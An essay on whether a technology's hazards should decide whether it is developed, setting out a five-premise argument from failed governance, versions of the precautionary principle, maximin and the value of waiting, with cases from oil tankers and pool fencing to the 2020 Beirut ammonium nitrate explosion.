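# Whether the hazards of a technology should decide whether it is developed at all

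## The question, and the argument from failed governance

Many useful things are dangerous, including fuels, fertilisers, industrial chemicals, reactors and some laboratory research. Societies mostly accept the danger and manage it with equipment, rules and inspectors. When these safeguards keep failing, a society can repair them, restrict the dangerous thing, or do without it. People who favour doing without it often begin by arguing that those in charge have had their chance to keep it safe and have failed.

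The hazards of crude oil have led to both repairs and restrictions. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled 38,500 tonnes of crude, which fouled 800 kilometres of coast, according to *Exxon Valdez*, an account by the French pollution centre Cedre. Oil shipping continued, but the ships improved. *Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (National Geographic, 2019) reports that all the world's tankers now have double hulls, and that spills of more than seven tons fell from a peak of 79 a year in the 1970s to six a year in the most recent decade. The spill figures come from ITOPF, a shipowners' association. The fall is very large, though not all of it can be credited to reforms made after 1989, because the figures start in the 1970s.

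Canada went further on the northern coast of British Columbia, where the *Oil Tanker Moratorium Act* (2019) bars tankers carrying more than 12,500 metric tons of crude or certain other oils from mooring, loading or unloading at ports. Canadians still pump, sell and burn oil.

Governments decided against mining in Antarctica. In June 1988 they adopted a convention to regulate it, but Australia announced in May 1989 that it would not sign, and France took the same position. In October 1991 the Antarctic Treaty parties adopted a protocol that prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*.

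### Hazard, risk, safeguards and governance failure

A hazard is the capacity of a thing to cause harm, however likely that harm is. A backyard swimming pool can drown a toddler, and this is true even when no children are nearby. Risk combines the harm a hazard could cause with the likelihood of that harm, so an open pool beside a nursery carries far more risk than the same pool on a farm that children never visit. Safeguards are the equipment, rules, inspection and organisations that keep a hazard from causing harm. For a pool, they include the fence and its latch, the law that requires them, the inspector, and the council that employs the inspector. Governance failure means that safeguards exist on paper but are missing, ignored or unenforced in practice.

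Safety agencies distinguish hazard from risk in much the same way. The Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Hazard and Risk* gives the example of water spilled on a floor. If someone blocks the entrance with a barrier, the hazard remains but the risk drops. *Hazard and Risk* from CCOHS, Canada's workplace safety centre, lists benzene as a hazard and leukaemia as the harm. Both agencies define risk as a likelihood and consider severity when they rank risks.

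Western Australia's regulation of private swimming pools is an example of governance failure. State law requires a barrier around any private pool with more than 30 centimetres of water, and councils must inspect each barrier every four years. Ombudsman Western Australia's *Investigation into ways to prevent or reduce deaths of children by drowning* examined the deaths of 16 children after incidents in swimming pools. In 13 cases, all of children under five, the pool had no barrier, a defective barrier, or something climbable beside the barrier. We can't tell from this how many of the 13 deaths inspections would have prevented, since someone can leave a garden chair by the fence the day after an inspection. But the inspection system was also weak. The law set no qualification for council inspectors, and new inspectors in the five councils that the Ombudsman studied trained by shadowing a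 colleague for two to four weeks. One council, Bayswater, had no dedicated pool inspector for much of a year because it could not find a suitable one.

Western Australians kept their pools while the state improved its safeguards. In mid-2015 more than 8,600 pools, around 6 per cent, were overdue for inspection. By June 2025 the number had fallen to 2,170, or 1.2 per cent, according to *Local governments pulling ahead on pool inspections*, a release from the state's building regulator, Building and Energy. Progress was uneven (in East Fremantle nearly 39 per cent of pools were still overdue), and an inspection done on time may still be done badly.

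Draining the pools would have worked better than any fence. The Health and Safety Authority ranks six types of control measure and puts eliminating the hazard first, because that leaves no risk of exposure. It puts protective equipment, such as masks and gloves, last. Doing without a dangerous thing is therefore ordinary workplace practice. The Authority also warns that elimination is not always achievable. The difficulty is usually what people would have to give up.

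### Four decisions and three kinds of halt

A call to "ban" something can mean banning research on it, its production, its transport or its use. Public argument tends to treat these as one decision, but U.S. law on toxic substances separates them. Section 2605 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lists manufacture, processing, distribution, use and disposal separately. It allows the regulator to require a warning label or record-keeping, cap the quantity, ban one use, or ban manufacture altogether. The regulator may go only as far as necessary to remove the unreasonable risk, and may limit a rule to particular areas.

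A restriction on transport alone can be very narrow. In February 2016 the United Nations' civil aviation body, ICAO (2016), barred lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft. Factories kept making the batteries and people kept using them. The ban did not cover the batteries inside passengers' own devices.

Stopping an early step in a technology's development generally stops the later ones, because a product has to be made before it can be shipped. Stopping a later step can leave the earlier ones open, as when the Antarctic parties forbade mining but still allowed mineral research. A halt to research stops the most steps, but the experiments that might lead to a dangerous product may also be the ones that would show how dangerous it is.

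Halts also differ in how they end. A moratorium is a halt that its makers intend to lift on a set date or once a stated condition is met. A phase-out is the scheduled end of something already in use, which gives users time to switch. A prohibition has no planned end, though its terms may include conditions for lifting it.

The official names are a poor guide. The battery measure went by the name of a prohibition, but it was a moratorium. Tests had shown that a fire in densely packed batteries might exceed what an aircraft's fire protection could handle, and ICAO would consider lifting the ban once controls were in place, including a packaging standard that it had asked the engineering body SAE International to develop. Canada's Oil Tanker Moratorium Act, on the other hand, has no end date and states no condition for ending, so it is a prohibition. (The transport minister can exempt individual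 tankers.)

The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) explains that the Antarctic mining ban does not expire in 2048, though many people take it for a fifty-year moratorium. Only the procedure for changing the ban will be different after that date. Until 2048 the consultative parties, the states that take part in governing Antarctica, would have to agree unanimously to lift it. After that any one of them may request a review conference, but a change would still need a majority that included three quarters of the 1991 parties, and then formal acceptance by three quarters of all parties, including every one of those from 1991. Either way, a legal regime for controlling mining would have to be in force first. On paper this resembles the battery ban, which also has a stated condition, but ICAO commissioned the work that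 would let it lift its ban, while the Antarctic parties regularly reaffirm theirs.

### The five premises

According to the argument from failed governance, people have shown that they cannot keep a technology safe, so they should not develop it. The full argument has five premises.

1. The possible harm is severe.
2. Avoiding that harm depends on safeguards.
3. Safeguards have failed in ways that are likely to recur and hard to repair.
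4. The loss from going without is acceptable, because substitutes exist or because the benefit is small beside the harm.
5. People can enforce going without, and doing so does not create a worse danger.

The conclusion is that people should not make the technology. With small changes, the same premises can support refusing to research, carry or use it. The inference relies on a modest rule, that people should not accept a severe danger if they can avoid it without giving up too much.

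In public debate the argument is usually shorter. After a disaster such as the 2020 explosion of stored ammonium nitrate in the port of Beirut, people point to the harm and the negligence and go straight to the conclusion. A related but more careful argument appears in Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues' *The Precautionary Principle* (1998), which concerns the family of rules under which serious possible harm can justify action before proof. Its signatories held that existing regulation had failed and asked for a review of all alternatives, "including no action".

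The short version is not enough, because the argument supports its conclusion only if all five premises are true. One premise is that the harm is severe. Offices often fail to mop up spills, but nobody concludes that they should do without water, because spills usually do little harm.

Premise 2, that avoiding the harm depends on safeguards, can be false in two ways. Engineers may be able to remove the hazard from the technology, which makes safeguards unnecessary. Or the technology may cause harm even when everyone handles it properly, as leaded petrol did. The Health and Safety Authority notes that petrol station attendants in Ireland were at risk of chronic lead poisoning until the lead was removed from the fuel. The good grounds for removing it did not depend on anyone having broken a rule.

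Premise 3 needs the most evidence. A past failure is at least as much a reason to repair the governance of a technology as to abandon the technology, as the tanker and swimming pool cases both show. Anyone arguing for abandonment has to explain why the next repair will not hold, perhaps because there are too many sites to inspect, or because the firms that profit from the technology also control the checks on it. The number of accidents cannot settle that question unless their causes are also known.

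Impressions of failure can also be wrong. When the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse began the work behind *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), they assumed that the United States had regulated risky technologies badly. After studying toxic chemicals, nuclear power and three other cases, they reported "a surprisingly intelligent process" and no catastrophe so far. They acknowledged that this record might be due to luck, or that some of the harm might not have appeared yet. Their finding also covered only the United States. Four years before the book was published, a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed several thousand people.

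Disputes over premise 4, the acceptable loss, are often about money. In October 2026 Canada's Conservatives tried to repeal the tanker ban, citing a company that wanted to ship up to 250,000 barrels of oil a day by rail and out through Prince Rupert. Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, said repeal would help secure better prices. The Liberal government defeated the bill, according to The Canadian Press' *Liberals vote to keep B.C. tanker ban in place* (2026). The government had already chosen a southern route to the Pacific for a proposed oil pipeline, which would leave the ban in place. A government with another route to the sea can more easily call the loss acceptable.

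A ban also has to be enforced, and it can lead to something worse. The Canadian law makes it an offence to get round the ban by ferrying oil between a large tanker and a closed port. Substitutes also carry risks. Laboratories now often use toluene in place of benzene. The Health and Safety Authority counts this as a gain because toluene is less toxic and not classed as a carcinogen, but it can cause severe neurological harm. If a ban drives people to a worse substitute, or moves the activity somewhere with weaker safeguards, it may have been better to accept the original danger.

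Since the argument needs all five premises, doubts about them add up. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true and the five are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 59 per cent. The premises are not in fact independent (the worse the harm, the larger the loss that people can reasonably accept to avoid it), so the calculation is only a reminder that the argument can be doubtful even if each premise is plausible. A false premise would not show that the technology should be developed, because a narrower restriction, or a ban on other grounds, may still be right.

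### A technology that does not exist yet

An undeveloped technology is a harder case because it has no accident record, users or measured benefits. Anyone who argues that safeguards will fail, or that the loss will be bearable, has to rely on analogy or theory.

Opponents of Antarctic mining were in this position in 1989, because nobody had mined the continent and they had no record of bad mining there to cite. They pointed instead to the Argentine vessel Bahia Paraiso, which had sunk near an American research station and spilled oil. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Antarctic Oil Spill Adds Fresh Fuel to Anti-Mining Campaign*, Catherine Wallace of the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition argued that mining would bring supply ships, drilling ships and eventually tankers to waters that had already proved unsafe for ships. The Exxon Valdez ran aground soon afterwards and deepened the doubts.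 The analogy is a good one for shipping, because any mine would have needed ships in those waters. It is less useful for judging how miners would have behaved under the 1988 convention, which never came into force.

The same article gives a reason for caution about premise 5. A spokesman for Australia's environment minister pointed out that refusing to sign the convention "won't necessarily prevent mining". If the convention had lapsed with no ban to replace it, miners might have faced fewer rules than before. The parties did negotiate the ban, in just under a year, and had no working mines to close.

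The argument also has theoretical support. People normally learn to manage complicated things by trial and error, and Morone and Woodhouse describe conditions in which this works poorly. A trial may expose the whole planet to the hazard. The damage may be irreversible, or nearly so, as when chemicals reach an aquifer that needs centuries to recover. Persuasive evidence of harm may come late, as it did for the pesticide DDT, where it took some twenty-five years to accumulate. There may also be too many possible hazards to monitor. When Morone and Woodhouse wrote, more than sixty thousand chemicals were in commercial use in the United States.

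Where those conditions hold, regulators who wait for an accident record must let an accident happen first. That makes learning from failure harmful, but it doesn't establish premise 3, which claims that safeguards will fail. Safeguards can work even then, as in Morone and Woodhouse's own cases, where regulators often tested before harm appeared, or assumed the worst and set limits accordingly.

The benefits are no easier to establish. Canadian politicians had a stated number of barrels to argue about, but when nobody has built a technology, the people who would have gained from it do not know who they are and do not object, which makes the loss easy to underrate. Promoters can also promise almost anything, because there is no product to check their claims against. Both problems are acute in proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all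 kinds of thinking.

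## The precautionary principle and the objection that it forbids everything

People who want to stop a technology before it has hurt anyone usually appeal to the precautionary principle. One of the two standard examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under it, governments facing threats "of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

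The other text, the Wingspread statement of 1998, goes further. In the wording that Raffensperger and colleagues published, "precautionary measures should be taken" whenever an activity threatens harm to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The statement does not require the harm to be serious or the measures to pass a test of cost. It also says that whoever proposes the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

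### Harm, evidence and remedy

Every version of the principle has to settle how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what remedy follows. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) describes four versions that the law professor Richard Stewart had distinguished. The mildest only stops officials from citing uncertainty as a reason not to regulate. Another adds a margin of safety by keeping an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. A stricter version requires the best available technology for activities that might do substantial harm, and the strictest prohibits them. The last two make an exception if supporters can show that the activity poses no appreciable risk.

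The argument from failed governance concludes that people should not make the technology at all, so it needs a version of the precautionary principle that prescribes a strict remedy. The Rio wording does not support that conclusion, because a government could accept it and still respond to a threat with a warning label.

Writers usually divide versions of the precautionary principle into weak and strong. In weak versions, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Hardly anyone objects to that, and Sunstein calls it a truism, though a useful one. But in a poll he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem. In strong versions, an activity is restricted in some way until its proponent shows that it is safe enough.

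The law professor Noah Sachs gives the fullest defence of the strong form in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). Sachs would presume in favour of regulation when an activity poses a serious threat to health or the environment, even if scientists do not fully understand the threat. The activity's proponent would have to overcome that presumption, but would not have to prove that there is no risk. Legislators would decide how much risk is acceptable, and could even use a cost-benefit test, as long as the proponent had to pass it.

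The main practical argument for putting the burden of proof on manufacturers is that it gives them a reason to find out whether their products are safe. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, American regulators had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before they could restrict it, so a manufacturer could gain by not testing its own products. Sachs reports that thirty-five years later, basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that had entered commerce, and regulators had restricted only five under the act's main provision. (Congress amended the law in 2016.) The European Union, by contrast, requires firms to provide basic safety data before they can sell any chemical they make or import in quantities of ten tons or more.

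Sachs also points out that strong precaution is already common. American law bans the sale of any new drug until the manufacturer has run clinical trials and convinced the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective. Pesticide makers carry a similar burden. The drug rules have not stopped companies from inventing medicines, which is good evidence against the claim that such a burden must end innovation.

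But requiring a licence is very different from deciding not to develop something. Before approval, a drug company can do research, make the drug and test it on volunteers, and it knows what kind of evidence will win approval. The same burden of proof becomes a ban in practice if nobody can say what evidence would be enough, or if getting the evidence requires doing the dangerous thing. Licensing also needs a competent regulator. Sachs concedes that review by an underfunded agency may be no more than a "fig leaf", and gives the lax oversight before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as an example. So if premise 3 of the argument from failed governance is true, and safeguards will keep failing, licensing may fail too.

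### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein objects that the strong principle gives no direction. Taken seriously, it is paralysing, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because each of these courses creates some danger. Genetically modified crops might damage ecosystems, but without them people might go hungrier or spray more pesticide. Long drug trials keep harmful medicines away from patients but also delay medicines that would have saved lives. A rule against every course that might do serious harm would therefore exclude both approving the drug and withholding it.

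Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they consider only some of the dangers. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and they tend to think of nature as benign. They notice hazards that come easily to mind, pay too little attention to probability, and forget the side effects of regulation. Governments are selective too. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, but less cautious about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood. It would be hard to justify calling either one more cautious overall.

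Sunstein attacks a severe version of the principle, and Sachs objects that few of the principle's defenders hold that version. The versions differ in all three parts.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full certainty | No delay of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
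| Sachs | Serious harm to health or the environment | Credible but incomplete | Regulation until the proponent shows that the risk is acceptable |
| Sunstein's target | Any possible risk to health, safety or the environment | Speculative, above a minimal level of plausibility | Regulation even at high economic cost |

The objection succeeds against the version in the last row. It is less damaging to Sachs, who answers it with examples. Every American state requires doctors to hold a licence. This keeps untrained people from performing surgery, but it also reduces the number of doctors, which can lead to deaths where doctors are scarce. Legislators acted despite the risks on both sides. Negotiators of the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, faced a similar conflict over the pesticide DDT, which damages wildlife but also kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria. They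 banned it, with an exception for countries that register to use it against mosquitoes.

Sachs is right that a precautionary law can deal with dangers on both sides. But in these cases someone first had to judge that untrained surgeons were worse than a shortage of surgeons, or that malaria justified some use of DDT. The principle did not supply those judgements. Sachs accepts that the principle should not govern every danger, and would leave many dangers that affect only a few people to the courts or to private contracts. Sunstein's objection still holds on one point, that no one can apply strong precaution without comparing the danger of acting with the danger of not acting.

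The philosopher Daniel Steel turned this comparison into a demand for proportionality, meaning that the remedy should fit the severity and plausibility of the harm. He sets two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also give a reason against it. Efficiency means that if two precautions are both consistent, people should prefer the cheaper one.

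A dispute over bacon shows how the requirements work. In the late 1970s American officials considered banning nitrites, which preserve cured meat, because they can react in the body to form compounds that cause cancer. But nitrites also suppress the bacterium that causes botulism, a rare but often fatal food poisoning, and nobody had found a single substitute that did everything they did. A rule against any practice that might cause fatal disease fails the test of consistency here, because it would have counted against both the nitrites and the ban. Botulism was a countervailing risk, a danger that the ban itself would create. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture chose a smaller remedy. It lowered the permitted level of nitrite and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false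 alarms* that within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of detectable amounts of the carcinogens.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Decision theorists have a more exact rule, called maximin, that resembles the precautionary principle. A person following it chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The rule can be used when probabilities are unknown, but it can also be far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields either 7 or 6 with one that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, even if the second has a 99 per cent chance of yielding 15.

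The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that people use maximin only under four conditions, adapted from John Rawls:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The people choosing care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The possible outcomes are realistic.

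These conditions partly answer Sunstein. Maximin applies only when at least one option guarantees an acceptable result, so it cannot exclude every option. But it gives no guidance when every option could end in disaster. Anyone who uses it against a new technology has to show that life without the technology is acceptable, which is close to premise 4 of the argument from failed governance.

Without the requirement of realism, any invented catastrophe could stop any project. The philosopher Hopster notes that several writers have proposed a minimum of plausibility, under names such as "anti-paranoia requirement". But the requirement is harder to apply than it looks, because deciding whether a scenario meets the minimum partly means judging how likely it is. Maximin was attractive because it seemed to make such judgements unnecessary.

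Gardiner believed that the restricted rule matches common intuitions about central cases such as climate change. *There is no core to precaution* disputes this and argues that no single decision rule captures what people do when they take precautions. The philosopher Martin Peterson proved that some kinds of precautionary decision rules conflict with other conditions that rational choices should meet. Defenders had replied that these proofs do not cover cases without usable probabilities, but *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends them to such cases. Restricting a rule to cases with unknown probabilities is therefore not enough to make it coherent.

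Cautious rules can also conflict. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, be unnecessary, or be useless, and would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. The worst result of treating the lake is then −17, since the lake could die anyway, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Maximin, which compares worst results, therefore favours doing nothing. Another rule, minimax regret, compares how far each choice could fall short of the best one available. Treating the lake could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by at most 7, so this rule favours treatment. Hansson thinks maximin gives the precautionary answer, while the economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret.

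### Who must settle the probability

Suppose a project has a value of 100 if it succeeds and −10,000 if it ends in catastrophe, while leaving it alone has a value of 0. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, the expected value of going ahead is 100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p*. At a chance of 0.1 per cent, this is +89.9, so the project looks worthwhile. At 5 per cent, it is −405. The break-even point is just under 1 per cent.

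Anyone who used maximin without Gardiner's conditions would refuse at both probabilities, and even at one in a billion, because the worst result of going ahead is always −10,000 and the worst result of refusing is 0. Under his conditions, a reliable estimate of 0.1 per cent is enough to set maximin aside. Maximin applies only if there is no reliable estimate and people care little about gaining the 100. People may care little about gaining a slightly better packaging material, but that is probably not true of a treatment for a common cancer.

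Two people can agree on all the values in this example and still disagree about the project, because one accepts the 0.1 per cent estimate and the other the 5 per cent estimate. If the evidence does not show which of them is right, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. The project stops if the proponent must show that the chance is below 1 per cent, and goes ahead if the regulator must show that it is above 1 per cent. Disputes about precaution are therefore often about who has to prove the probability.

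Wrongly stopping the project loses an expected 89.9, while wrongly allowing it loses an expected 405. If one of the two estimates must be right, going ahead makes sense only for someone at least 82 per cent sure of the lower one. This favours putting the burden on the proponent. Sachs adds that the proponent is usually best placed to do the research and will profit from the result. But a proponent also has a motive to find the project safe, and Hansen and Tickner cite the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette's argument that people with an interest in a technology typically underestimate its dangers. Someone independent therefore has to judge the evidence.

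A larger catastrophe makes the burden much heavier. If the harm is 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, the break-even chance falls to about 0.01 per cent. It would be very hard to show that a machine nobody has built has less than one chance in ten thousand of causing a disaster, yet under some proposals to ban superintelligence, its developers would be asked to show roughly that. Evidence can't settle whether this is fair, because the question is who should lose when the evidence runs out. For related reasons, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, defend the principle as a political one rather than a rule of personal morality.

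### The value of waiting

People can often wait instead of either going ahead with a technology or refusing it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a step is irreversible and better information may arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. They had in mind decisions such as whether to develop a wild area, where a developer can put off building until next year but cannot restore the wilderness afterwards.

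Suppose that an irreversible step has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 200. Acting now has an expected value of 80 − 40, or 40, so it looks worthwhile on a simple calculation. Now suppose that waiting means a loss of 10 but reveals which outcome would follow. People would then go ahead only in the good case, so waiting is worth 80 − 10, or 70. It would still be the better choice with any loss below 40.

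Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information it brings is imperfect. With a test that never raises a false alarm but detects only half of the bad cases, people would go ahead in all the good cases and in the bad cases that the test missed, and waiting would be worth 80 − 20 − 10, or 50. If the test detected only a quarter of the bad cases, waiting would be worth 40, the same as acting at once.

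Waiting does not help when people can learn nothing without building the technology. The delay lowers the expected value by 10, to 30, and leaves them facing the same gamble. In that case a moratorium is worse than going ahead, and if going ahead is unacceptable, the honest alternative is a prohibition. Supporters of any proposed halt should therefore be able to name the research that could change their minds and explain how people could do it safely during the halt.

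Information can also come too late to use. In early 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the flu of 1918, and American health officials feared a pandemic. As Hansen and Tickner recount, one member of an expert committee suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of danger. Several officials reportedly considered and rejected this because people would fall ill while the vaccine was being distributed. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came. The vaccine was associated with a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, which affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

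### Late warnings and false alarms

Sunstein's objection and the replies to it leave open how often societies err by taking too little precaution or too much. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two large collections of case studies. The first, from 2001, covered hazards to workers, the public and the environment between 1896 and 2000, and whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. Asbestos is among its best-known cases. edie's report on the first collection, *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, mentions hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling asbestos, and the collapse of overfished stocks in Canada, California and Scotland. The editors asked contributors to judge each decision by the outlook of its time, not with hindsight.

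These cases show that ignoring early warnings can lead to severe harm, but not how often early warnings are right, because the editors chose cases in which the warnings had been right. The editors looked for false alarms and invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found none they considered suitable.

Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in the 2013 collection, using a definition and method from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least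 67 per cent, that the danger did not exist. They relied on international scientific reviews where these existed, then on national reviews, then on journal articles.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
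| Critics considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one danger could create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Only four of the 88 cases were confirmed false alarms. This is striking because most of the cases came from a few authors who thought regulation had gone too far and had every reason to choose convincing examples. Several of those authors had dismissed dangers that turned out to be real, including damage to the ozone layer.

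Four is nevertheless a low estimate. More than a third of the cases are unsettled, and the definition excludes them from the count until scientists are confident that there is no harm, which is difficult to establish. The count also excludes the six trade-offs, although a measure that replaces one danger with another is exactly what worries Sunstein. The classification involves judgement, as the authors say, and Tickner was not neutral, having contributed to the 1998 publication that contained the Wingspread statement. The authors defended the American halt in nuclear construction partly by pointing to the cost of reactors and to radioactive waste. Those may be good reasons to build fewer reactors, but high costs do not show that regulators were right about the danger of accidents.

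One of the four false alarms concerned saccharin, a sweetener that had caused bladder cancer in rats. American authorities required warning labels on it in 1977, but most scientists now think it does not affect people in the same way. Another concerned food irradiation, which kills bacteria. Regulators were slow to permit it, and the World Health Organization judged it safe for consumers in 1981 at the doses it reviewed. In the other two, the swine flu campaign and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned, the government took precautions by doing more, and the flu campaign injured people. These two cases support Sunstein's point that precaution does not always mean holding back.

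Hansen and Tickner conclude that the costs of the four false alarms were mainly economic, and that fear of such errors should not prevent justified precautions. The evidence supports this conclusion fairly well for substances already in use, but is much less informative about technologies that nobody has developed. Doctors can count deaths from asbestos, but an invention abandoned early would be unlikely to appear on a list of regulatory mistakes, however many lives it might have saved.

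### Asking how to deploy a technology

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, recommends in *The PP and innovation* that regulators ask how and under which conditions people should use a technology, rather than choose between allowing and banning it. The paper imagines an official with modern scientific knowledge who has to decide whether to approve the first steam engine. This official might well refuse because of global warming. But steam power also enormously improved material living standards, and nobody in the early 1800s could have predicted either result, let alone their probabilities.

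The official could instead approve small trials, monitor their effects on health and the environment, review the permission at set intervals and change the rules as evidence came in. This gets the value of waiting without stopping altogether. It also works when people can learn only by building, because they build a little and learn from that.

For most technologies this is good advice, and it fits the record of oil tankers and swimming pools, which people made safer while continuing to use them. But it works only if the trial is small enough that its worst result is tolerable, the trial reveals the dangers that would appear at full scale, and officials are willing and able to stop if the results are bad. A few early steam engines would have met the first condition but failed the second, since they could not have revealed what a century of burning coal would do to the climate. If inspectors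 already fail to enforce ordinary safety rules, there is little reason to expect them to meet the third condition by withdrawing permission from a profitable industry after its trial period. And if the technology can spread by itself, as a living organism can, even a small release may be impossible to reverse, so regulators have to decide whether to allow it before they can learn from a trial.

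## Ammonium nitrate and failures of storage

The accident record for ammonium nitrate is more than a century long, so nobody has to guess how people will behave with it. Ammonium nitrate is a cheap fertiliser that farmers spread as small grains, and mines and quarries use it for blasting. It makes other things burn more fiercely, though it does not burn by itself, and it may explode if a fire around it gets out of control.

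Premise 3 of the argument from failed governance is that safeguards will keep failing. Whether the accidents support it depends on what caused the failures. A governance failure is local if it comes from faults in one port, company or state, and general if it comes from the ordinary way people make, sell and store ammonium nitrate. Well-run countries will have general failures too. A local failure is a reason to fix the faults there or to keep ammonium nitrate away from that place. Evidence of general failure is needed to justify giving it up everywhere.

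### Beirut

In September 2013 the Rhosus, a Moldovan-flagged cargo ship, left Georgia with 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, bound for Mozambique according to its papers. Human Rights Watch's *They Killed Us from the Inside* (2021) traces what happened next through more than 100 documents. According to the captain, the ship's operator ordered a stop in Beirut to pick up survey equipment and so pay for passage through the Suez Canal. But the ship was already full, and its hatch covers began to buckle during loading. It was also unseaworthy and in debt, and the Lebanese authorities impounded it in December.

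The captain's lawyers wrote to the port in April 2014, urging officials to prevent "a maritime catastrophe" and attaching a 16-page list of earlier ammonium nitrate disasters. The head of maritime transport passed on the warning that the ship could sink, but left out the history of deadly explosions and the advice about careful storage. In June a judge ordered the transport ministry to unload the cargo and store it somewhere suitable, with proper precautions. Taking it off a leaking ship was sensible, but in October it went into hangar 12, a badly secured warehouse that was close to homes and businesses and also held flammable or explosive goods.

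Officials then tried for years to get rid of it, without success. Customs officers repeatedly asked judges for permission to sell or re-export the cargo, but the judges kept telling them that they were using the wrong procedure. Legal experts told Human Rights Watch that customs could have auctioned it without a judge's permission. In February 2016, tests showed that the ammonium nitrate was strong enough to fall under Lebanon's weapons law, which requires army approval for imports. The army command replied that it did not need the material.

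In 2020 an investigator from State Security, one of several security agencies at the port, found that the hangar had a broken door, a hole in the wall and no guard. He warned that a fire would cause a huge explosion with "catastrophic consequences". On 1 June the public prosecutor ordered guards and repairs. State Security wrote to the president and prime minister only on 20 July, and its letter focused on theft and left out the warning of a huge explosion. On 4 August a fire broke out in the hangar. The repair work may have started it. The head of a nearby fire station reportedly sent a crew after a security officer told him that the hangar held only fireworks.

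In 2021, Human Rights Watch counted 218 dead, and its *Lebanon* (2025) raised the figure to at least 236. About 7,000 people were hurt, and more than 300,000 lost the use of their homes. The World Bank put the material damage at $3.8 billion to $4.6 billion.

The company that owned the cargo was a shell, and Human Rights Watch doubts that Mozambique was the real destination. Estimates of how much exploded range from 500 tons to nearly all of it. MTV Lebanon's *تفجير المرفأ... بالأسماء*, published on 4 December 2026, reports that French and German experts working for the investigating judge have ruled out the full 2,750 tonnes, because that would have done far more damage. If they are right, much of the cargo may have been stolen, and the thefts may have saved lives in Beirut while endangering people elsewhere.

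Much of this failure was local. A "temporary" committee had run the port since 1993, with its seven seats divided among Lebanon's main political factions. Ministries, customs and security agencies had overlapping powers, so each could treat the cargo as someone else's responsibility. The interior minister of 2014 and the head of another security agency both admitted knowing about the cargo on the ship but said it was outside their jurisdiction.

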